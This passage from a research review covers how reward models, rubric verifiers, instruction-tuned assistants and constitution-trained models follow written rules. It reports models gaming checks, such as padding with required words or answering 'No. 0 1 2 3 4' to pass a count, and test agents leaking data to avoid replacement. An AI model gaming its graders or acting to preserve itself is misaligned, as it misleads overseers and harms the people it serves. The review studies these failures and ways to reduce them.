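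Wang and colleagues also corrected RewardAnything's published RM-Bench score from 86.4% to 83.1%, because Yu and colleagues had averaged over samples instead of over the benchmark's four domains.

### When the principle doesn't settle the matter

When a written principle doesn't settle a choice, a reward model may fall back on its own preferences. Yu and colleagues explored this using the hard part of RM-Bench, which compares detailed but incorrect answers with brief but correct ones. RewardAnything scored 82.5% with a principle based only on correctness and 81.6% with one that used length only to break ties. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. A list of goals alone sometimes worked less well than the vague statement "Good responses are preferred", while a list with rules for resolving conflicts worked best.

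Some of this is expected, because the benchmark always counts the correct answer as better and a principle with equal weights doesn't. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating such cases as undecided. For example, if one answer is more accurate, the other is briefer and friendlier, and the rubric doesn't rank its criteria, then neither answer wins. A judge that picks a winner anyway has added a value judgment that isn't in the rubric.

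Pan and colleagues gave six open models the correct score for each criterion, so the models didn't have to assess the answers. All six made no errors on the control cases, in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal. But on 1,345 conflicts, they named an unsupported winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a model picked the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer had won on more criteria, although the models were explicitly told not to decide this way.

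Stronger models also name a winner when human ratings conflict. In a test on real conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 16 of 45 cases even with an explicit rule, and one of the open models did so in 35 of 46.

### Letting the model write the principles

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles, so the user doesn't need to supply one. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to read a prompt and its answers, write principles that suit them, criticise each answer and score it from 1 to 10. It can do this several times and add up the scores. If three attempts give one answer 7, 6 and 8 and another 8, 5 and 6, the first wins by 21 to 19. A second model can pick out the more reliable attempts before the scores are added.

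The researchers, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, started from Google's Gemma-2-27B. They first fine-tuned it on sampled evaluations that gave the highest score to the answer known to be best. For difficult prompts, they told the model which answer was best, and it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. They then trained the model with RL, giving an evaluation a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

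Before building the system, the researchers tested whether principles help a judge. For each item, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times, and they kept the principles that led to the known correct answer. They compared these with the principles each judge wrote for itself. The table gives accuracy on difficult chat questions and on answers to checkable instructions.

| Judge | Principles | Difficult chat | Checkable instructions |
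|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-written | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles barely changed the results, except that they helped Gemma on difficult chat questions. Filtered principles helped in every case. This separates two abilities, choosing the right principle and applying it. Pitis and colleagues express the same distinction as a bound. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between two answers under the right principle, Δ₁ the model's estimate under that principle, and Δ₂ its estimate under the principle it has guessed. Then

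|Δ − Δ₂| ≤ |Δ − Δ₁| + |Δ₁ − Δ₂|

The first term on the right is the error in applying the correct principle, and the second is the effect of guessing a different one. Giving the model a good principle removes the second term but not the first. Replacing GPT-4o's own principles with filtered ones adds only 1.9 points on each test, so most of its mistakes remain.

The true benefit of a good principle may be even smaller, because the researchers used the correct answers to filter the principles. A principle can pass the filter by hinting at the answer. Pitis and colleagues mention the extreme case, a context that states which response is preferred. For Gemma, the filtered principles also came from a stronger model.

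Later work also finds that models have trouble writing good criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges do better with rubrics written by people than with their own, a persistent gap that extra computation when the judges are run doesn't close. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the ReVeR system ranks answers by strict rules first and uses scores on broader principles to break ties. Ties occurred in 41–42% of pairs, and the better answer scored higher on the principles in 58–59% of those, not far above chance.

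Wang and colleagues point out that users can't give DeepSeek-GRM their own principles. Its training also rewards only the final choice, so the model earns full reward for choosing the right answer even if its critique ignores the principles. High scores show that the system predicts common preferences well, but they provide little evidence that it could follow an unfamiliar policy.

### Training another model on the scores

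A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor teacher, because training on its scores rewards its mistakes too.

Some early results are encouraging. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RewardAnything, using 2,000 prompts and one principle from outside their collection. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and refuse fewer harmless requests. The trained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests, still refused most harmful ones, and offered alternatives more often. The principle is new and fairly complicated, but it describes behaviour that most people would like anyway.

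Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reasoning version of their reward model. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with a conventional reward model. The conventional reward model didn't write out its reasoning, so the principles may not account for all of the difference.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for grading mistakes that training exploits. Each medical or scientific prompt in their study has its own rubric. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how many of the verifier's newly credited criteria were unanimously rejected by three stronger models.

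| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stays at 15–21% | stays at 19–28% |

With the weaker verifier, most of the later apparent improvement in medicine was not real. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

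The gap's growth during training is better evidence than its size, since the stronger judges also make mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a constant bias in either judge shifts its scores by a fixed amount, so it can't make the gap widen.

The verifiers' mistakes resemble the shortcuts guard models take. In 36.0% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug when the criterion required both the drug and the dose. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

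Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without stronger judges. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to give the same answers without the rubric. With the weaker verifier, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, at about the point where the answers stopped improving according to the stronger judges.

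Even with a good verifier, gpt-oss-120b, training made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges without a rubric preferred the original. The rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular points, so a model can raise its score by writing more, even if the verifier applies every criterion correctly.

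## Assistants trained on checkable instructions and tested on new ones

A guard or reward model applies a rule to an existing answer, but an assistant has to write an answer that follows the rule. This can be a stricter test of whether a model uses the rule's text. An answer rarely contains exactly five numbers by accident, so a model that ignores an instruction to include exactly five will nearly always fail.

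Around 2021, developers began instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on many tasks described in words. They then tested the models on kinds of task left out of the training. T0, an early example, was trained on over 60 datasets with hundreds of handwritten prompts. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested it on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task missing from its training. Without any worked examples, T0 did clearly better than chance, while models without instruction tuning, including the much larger GPT-3, did barely better than chance. But the smaller version of T0 did about as well when the prompt asked something misleading, such as whether the text was sports news. Only T0++, which was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with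 every kind of bad one, and even it did surprisingly well with the bad ones.

### Constraints that a program can check

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on transfer to new instructions. The experiment used constraints that a short program can check, such as mentioning a certain word at least three times. IFEval, the standard benchmark of this kind, has only 25 constraint templates. Many leading models, some with as few as two billion weights, scored above 80% on it. Some developers had trained their models on the same templates.

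Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new constraints for the IFBench benchmark and 29 others for training. One test constraint is to write two statements for every question. They attached the test constraints to 300 unreleased requests from real users, so that both the request and the constraint would be new. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's templates. The gap in scores between the two benchmarks doesn't prove this, because the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be difficult. A model trained on neither benchmark's constraints might do worse on IFBench too.

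An experiment that changed only the numbers in familiar templates gives cleaner evidence. For instance, the researchers trained a model with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. So what a model learns can be partly specific to the values it trained on, even when the template is the same. But some of the loss may occur because most answers are shorter than 40 sentences anyway, so a limit that loose teaches a model little about being brief.

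### What improved transfer

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models by adding one to six constraints to each request and rewarding the model for each constraint it met. They used the same group-based form of RL as AdaGuard's developers. The main model they started from was Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After training, its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1.

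Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's requests have at most three and IFBench's at most two. Perhaps a model that must meet several constraints at once can't rely on a fixed response to each one.

The evidence on the number of constraint types is weaker. The researchers trained on all 29 new templates plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number made less difference on IFBench. They still recommend variety, but every run included the 29 new templates, so the experiment can't show how few would be enough. In *VerIF* (2025), RL on five broad types of constraint improved performance on most of IFEval's types, including some that training didn't cover, though the covered types gained more. A pretrained language model may need fewer rules than the small models trained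 on artificial rules, which needed hundreds or thousands, because it has already learned a lot about words, sentences and formats.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared RL with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the same prompts for both. DPO trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. In this comparison, the chosen answers met every constraint and the rejected ones failed at least one.

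| Starting model and training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| + DPO on constraints | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| + RL on constraints | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu after SFT and general DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| + DPO on constraints | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| + RL on constraints | 89.7 | 30.6 |

RL did better each time, by nine or ten points on the templates used in training but only one to three on the new ones. With 300 requests, a 1.3-point gap is about four requests. Most of RL's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from constraints the model was trained on.

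Written reasoning may matter more for new constraints. Llama and Qwen models that went through RL without prior instruction tuning, and reasoned before answering, scored 54.1 and 53.7 on IFBench. Their instruction-tuned counterparts scored 44.6 and 45.9, although they did slightly better on IFEval. The starting model and the prompt format changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

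Varying where the constraint appears also helped one model. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9 on IFBench after training on single requests, and 54.8 when training also included conversations in which the user received an ordinary answer and then asked for a rewrite that met the constraint.

### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

The checking program doesn't measure the quality of the answer. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models received a question about a flower shop's profits, with instructions to include certain words and write at least 972 words. It repeated the required words over and over and never solved the problem.

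To discourage this, the researchers added a general reward model. An answer that met a constraint gained a bonus if the reward model scored it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. The table includes AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
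| RL on constraints, with reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but the gain on new constraints shrank from 19 points to less than five.

Strong recent models have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well until they added a constraint to include exactly five numbers. The model then answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

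Another study repeated Pyatkin and colleagues' training on five versions of Qwen and Tülu models. The average share of IFBench constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a 1-to-10 scale, as rated by a language model.

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and an answer *y*,

log *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *P*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *P*(*y* | *x*) + a constant

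The program's reward stands in for the first term, whether the answer meets the constraints, but omits the second, how natural the answer is as a reply to the request alone. Adding the second term directly as a reward failed in a new way. The smallest model's answers became repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict. They grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

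Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards naturalness only within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The range runs between the average log-likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone. Suppose they are −1.8 and −1.2, and a new answer meets all the constraints. It earns the ordinary reward of 1 if its log-likelihood is −5, 1.1 if it is −1.5, and nothing if it is −0.7, because a value that high suggests repetition.

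With CALIF, the models met 34.6% of the constraints and kept a quality score of 4.6. When training turned a failed constraint into a success, quality fell by 0.3 points on average, compared with 2.1 points under the ordinary reward. This suggests most of the loss in quality was avoidable, though the models trained with CALIF also met fewer constraints and may have missed those hardest to combine with a good answer.

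CALIF's gains also extended to other kinds of instructions. On three benchmarks where a language model grades answers against written criteria, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the program's reward alone beat them in only 14.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tried a different remedy. Each of their tasks is to write a document that follows a given outline and meets constraints on particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German and explain a tournament's origins. A language model judges the content, so an empty document that meets every formatting rule scores almost nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks or on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, and measured the change in points.

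| Benchmark | Pyatkin and colleagues' data | LIFT data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF (criteria by experts) | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench (varied instructions) | −0.8 | +0.3 |

On the first dataset, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 while the reward reached its maximum. Training on Goldstein and colleagues' data avoided this problem, but improved scores by only about one point or less outside their own benchmark. Preventing empty answers is therefore not enough to make training carry over widely.

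Transfer was much better within the LIFT tasks. When a larger Qwen model was trained only on constraints for particular sections, it improved on whole-document constraints by about 69% as much as when it was trained on both kinds. When it was trained only on whole-document constraints, it improved on section constraints by about 47% as much.

### Current scores

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54% and 59% for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general ranking.

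These scores are far above those from 2025, but they don't necessarily show better transfer. The test constraints have been public since July 2025, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. The ranking also counts only constraints met, so a model can score higher with a worse answer that meets more of them.

Performance also depends on the form of the constraints. On Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 when constraints apply to particular sections and 0.71 when they apply to the whole document. Kimi K3, an open model, scores 0.95 and 0.84. A newer benchmark, *ComplexIF* (2026), spreads the constraints over several turns of a conversation and includes only tasks where a strong model met every constraint.

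### A safety policy in the assistant's prompt

Formatting constraints seldom conflict with a model's safety training, but a company's content policy often does. For example, a game studio may want violent scenes that an ordinary assistant would refuse to write. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to obey a "safety config", a written policy in the system prompt that describes which risky content is allowed.

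The researchers generated the training policies from a list of eight kinds of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A policy can allow any subset of these, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. They put each subset into ten handwritten templates, producing 2,560 differently worded policies. They held out weapons, drugs and sexual content to test unseen policies. If those three were among the eight, training could have used at most 2⁵ = 32 subsets, or 320 policies.

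Each training request came with four policies. One allowed no risks, one allowed some of the risks in the request, one allowed all of them, and one allowed a set of risks that only partly overlapped with them. The training data therefore contained counterfactual pairs, in which the same request appeared under different policies.

GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed wrote candidate answers. The researchers gave each answer a small penalty for every allowed risk it contained, a medium penalty for not addressing the request, and a large penalty for every forbidden risk. For example, if the penalties were 0.1, 1 and 3, and the policy allowed violence but not hate speech, answers to a request for a fight scene might get these scores.

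| Answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A violent fight scene | 0.1 |
| A refusal | 1 |
| A violent fight scene with racist abuse | 3.1 |

The fight scene can be the preferred answer, with either of the other two as the rejected one. If the policy forbade violence, the fight scene's penalty would be 3 and the refusal would become the preferred answer. The researchers produced 122,000 pairs this way and used them for SFT and then DPO.

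The CoSA-Score measures helpfulness and compliance together. Each answer gets a helpfulness rating *h* from 0 to 1 and a value *f*, which is 1 if the answer complies with the policy and −1 if it doesn't. The score is the average of *h* × *f*. A compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 counts as 0.8, an equally helpful violation as −0.8, and a refusal as 0. So a model can't score well by refusing everything, but one that ignores the policy and answers only harmless requests can still get a positive score.

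| Model, with the policy in its prompt | Score, seen policies | Score, unseen policies | Helpful and compliant, unseen | Helpful but violating, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| + SFT | 0.238 | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| + SFT and DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.264 | 0.212 | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | 0.226 | 0.142 | 48.1% | 28.6% |

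Most of the benefit carried over to the held-out risks. Training raised Llama's score by 0.226 on seen policies and 0.202 on unseen ones. The trained model still scored lower on the unseen policies, but so did the original Llama, which suggests those policies are harder.

A model could become more helpful just by refusing less, whatever the policy. The version of GPT-4o without safety training, for example, gives many helpful answers but violates the policy in over a quarter of cases. SFT alone had some of this effect on Llama. DPO then halved the violations without making the model less helpful, so the model must have learned something about when to refuse. It still broke unseen policies more often than the original Llama did.

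Zhang and colleagues also built CoSApien, a test with five realistic policies and 200 requests written by people. The game studio's policy, for example, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. This is a finer distinction than any in the training policies, which allow or forbid whole categories. Human raters judged 77% of the trained model's answers to be helpful and within the policy, and 8% to be helpful but in violation of it. For a comparison Llama model, given five worked examples instead of this training, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. Both models did worst on requests that the policy only partly allowed, but there were only 21 of these.

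Later work has mostly used CoSApien to test judges. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) uses it to test guards because CoSApien's policies can contradict the lists of harms the guards were trained on. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that takes the policy as input and can be used to train other assistants. They deleted categories and added new ones, so that verdicts changed in both directions.

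Jiang and colleagues also had language models write stricter and more lenient versions of the same category. The version meant to be stricter often wasn't, so the researchers kept a pair only if content flagged under the lenient version was reliably flagged under the stricter one too. People agreed with the order in 85 of 100 sampled pairs. The reward model has an F1 of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, slightly above DynaGuard's score. The researchers report that assistants trained on its scores balance helpfulness and safety better than those trained with earlier methods.

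### Instructions that contradict training habits

Some harmless instructions are hard for models to follow because training has rewarded the opposite. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions covering eight types of such instructions, half in English and half in Chinese. In one question, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five wrong.

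OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English half, with 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering, ranked fifth among the tested models on IFEval but 15th on this benchmark. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Some habits are harder for models to override than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed 72% of the English instructions to write code without comments, but none of those to give deliberately wrong answers. This resembles the behavior of the reward models that followed ordinary criteria but kept preferring good answers when the criterion was to prefer bad ones.

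*Inverse IFEval* finds that reasoning helps. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scores 54.2% in English, compared with 40.3% for the version without it. Reasoning helps most with deliberately wrong answers, where the score rises from 22% to 58%, but on "question correction" it lowers the score from 35% to 6%. In one question correction item, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total for 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The model should point out that the right answer, 1,520, isn't an option, but no instruction tells it to. This part of the test therefore measures whether a model notices a mistake, and including it makes the overall score understate how much reasoning helps with unusual instructions.

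### Agents given another company's policy

A direct test of transfer would train an agent on one company's policy document and test it under another's. The nearest evidence comes from a guard that reads records of what web agents did. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) trained the guard on policies and records from four domains and tested it on a fifth, holding out each domain in turn. Accuracy was around 93% on the training domains and averaged 90.8% on the held-out ones.

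The paper treats the small drop as evidence that the guard didn't just learn the quirks of its training data. The drop rules out quirks specific to one domain, but not differences in wording shared by all five domains, like those that can be detected in other benchmarks by counting words. Judging a finished record is also easier in one respect than acting, because an agent has to remember the policy while completing the customer's task.

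Following an unfamiliar company's rules is still hard for chatbots when several apply at once. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, invented 30 companies with their own policies and wrote requests that required a chatbot to handle more than one policy in the same reply. Each request came with a list of what the reply should provide and avoid. Across nine models, the error rate was 33.1%. The study didn't train the models on some companies' policies and test them on others', so it doesn't show whether practice with one company's rules would help with another's.

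## Training a constitution into the model's weights

The guards, reward models and assistants above had the policy in their prompts. Developers of the leading assistants also write a constitution or model spec, a much longer document that states how their model should behave and why. They train the model to behave that way even when the document is not in its prompt. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has 30,000 words, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026).

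A constitution is too long for training to demonstrate every principle in every situation, so examples of some principles must also produce the behaviour that the others require. This can fail because an example usually fits several rules. A model that declines to help with a burglary may have learned to avoid harm, to obey the law, or to refuse any request that mentions stealing.

### Constitutional AI

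Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to reduce the need for people to label harmful answers. The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage (*Public Constitutional AI*, 2024). *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the supervised stage.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. A user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, and the model starts to discuss traffic and security cameras.
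2. A model with access to the constitution criticises this answer and rewrites it. The new answer calls the plan illegal and unwise, and declines to help.
3. The developers fine-tune the helpful model on the original request and the rewritten answer.

The second stage replaces human judges with a language model.

1. A model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A feedback model reads both answers and one principle, drawn at random from the constitution, and gives a probability that each answer is better. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the first answer's share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.
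3. The developers train a preference model, which is a kind of reward model, to reproduce these shares.
4. They train the assistant by RL on the preference model's scores.

Only the critic and the feedback model receive the constitution as input. Unlike RewardAnything, the preference model never receives a principle, so a developer who changes the constitution has to produce new comparisons and retrain.

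### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 for models that reason before they answer. The method trains them on reasoning about the rules as well as on good answers.

1. The developers put the relevant part of the safety specification in the prompt with a user's request, and a model reasons about the rules and answers.
2. A judge that has the specification selects the examples that follow it.
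3. The developers delete the specification from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model thus learns to recall the rules from memory.
4. In RL, a judge with the specification scores the model's answers but doesn't see its reasoning.

A model that can recall a rule and reason about it might apply it to a case unlike any in training. It might also learn to reason its way around the rule, as happened in an experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), described below.

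### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how much detail a constitution needs. They wanted to stop chatbots from expressing five traits, including desires for power and self-preservation. One constitution had four principles for each trait. In the other, they told the feedback model to prefer whatever was best for humanity.

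The researchers trained preference models with 175 billion weights. Two learned from the same questions and answers, so that only the principles differed. A third used the general constitution with 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmless answer to a risky one on nine sets of questions about related traits.

The general constitution worked nearly as well as the specific one on some traits and slightly worse overall. It did worst on the trait of insisting on a personal identity, where the models preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general constitution was effective only in the largest model, with performance jumping between 52 and 175 billion weights.

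The third model was also better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a conventional preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the third model's training hadn't targeted such answers. The researchers added human data on helpfulness and used the resulting model to train an assistant. Crowdworkers rated this assistant nearly as harmless as one trained with the usual constitution, and it expressed less interest in power and survival.

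The transfer is real but narrower than it sounds. The "single principle" was nine differently worded questions. Three of them mentioned the AI's own interests or desires, which are close to the traits in the test. A quarter of the assistant's RL prompts were attempts to provoke ordinary harmful answers, so it had plenty of practice with them. The assistant also stopped expressing preferences on almost anything. For example, it declined to give an opinion when asked whether it would say that immigrants should be welcome. This general habit may explain some of its lack of interest in power.

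Kundu and colleagues conclude that specific principles still give finer control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. Vague moderation policies have the same problem.

### The same requests under different constitutions

Training several models on the same requests with different constitutions gives better evidence that the text matters. Del Pinal and colleagues did this with four constitutions, one each based on consequences, duties, virtues and subordination to humans. They trained each copy of a small Mistral model on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. For some copies, the examples covered many kinds of harm. For others, they covered only harassment, with no examples that also involved weapons, or only illegal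 acts, with no examples that also involved misinformation.

Even the narrowly trained copies were much safer than the original on a general test and on harms left out of their training. This held for all four constitutions, so the result may show only that a model trained to refuse one kind of harm will refuse others.

The copies' ethical opinions are more informative. For example, the narrowly trained consequentialist model agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. Since the requests were the same, the difference must come from the answers that each constitution produced. But those answers may have stated their ethical reasons openly, which would have given the models direct examples of the opinions being tested. The constitutions also differed in how well they carried over, and the one that gave the safest model after broad training didn't always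 give the safest model after narrow training.

### Teaching the document before the behaviour

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) propose adding a training stage that teaches the model why it should behave in a certain way before showing it examples.

1. Pretraining on ordinary text produces a base model.
2. In midtraining, the model learns from a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec's content and the reasons for it. They resemble pretraining text, not conversations with an assistant.
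3. In alignment fine-tuning, the model learns from conversations in which the assistant behaves as the spec requires.

In their main demonstration, Li and colleagues used two specs that contain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but justify them differently. They midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, one on each spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

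| | Affordability spec | America spec |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the documents | accessible, affordable things are better | things from American culture are better |
| Fine-tuning examples | cream cheese over Brie, and similar | the same |
| New behaviour | prefers cheaper options in art, transport and fashion | takes more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions |

The result held over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the cheese examples showed the values more weakly, so the examples helped even though they didn't mention art or politics.

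This comparison uses two models that differ only in the rule they learned, as the opening section suggested for rules in the weights. It shows that the documents determined how the models extended the examples. Because the documents supplied the principle, the comparison is not evidence that a model can work out a principle from examples.

### From conversations to agents

The method also worked in a more realistic setting. In the agentic misalignment tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may soon be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without any tools. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

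| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out its RL stage, so these numbers don't show how midtraining compares with the full method. Models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same rate. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate close to zero without midtraining, and the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods.

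Li and colleagues had written a spec that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The test therefore measures whether a model trained on text about this guidance follows it in a new situation for which it was given no demonstrations.

Readers raised other objections when the researchers presented the work online. One was that a model that already knows it is an AI in training might treat the documents as a temporary role. The researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before a model has any identity as an assistant. The agentic experiment was an exception because it tested whether the method could improve finished models. The researchers also conceded that a capable model might later work out that the documents were synthetic.

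Another reader pointed out that the documents discuss the spec but don't include it, so the models probably couldn't recite it the way a Claude model had recited its own constitution. The method may therefore differ from Anthropic's own training. A third reader asked whether the results depended on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

### Rules with and without reasons

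Li and colleagues also used midtraining to compare three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added many detailed subrules, and one added explanations of the values behind each rule, at about the same length as the subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. The table shows how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

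| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Extra length can't explain why reasons did better than subrules here.

Reasons also helped when Anthropic put them in the example answers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in 22% of tests similar to the email scenario. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in very similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

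A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Its quality depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt; without that step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

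Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from giving reasons for a constitution's rules. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules, using documents, fine-tuning and RL. One constitution gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. The models learned these justifications and could repeat them, but differed little in tests of honesty and harmful behaviour.

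The two studies may disagree because one gave better reasons for its rules. In the third constitution, the reason to avoid harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That doesn't help a model much in working out which actions are harmful, while Li and colleagues' explanations could help it interpret each rule. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and training.

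### Rules described but never demonstrated

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, come closest to answering this section's question. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages, either by a written charter or by price. Under the charter, if two qualified crews want the same voyage, the crew with fewer voyages that year gets it.

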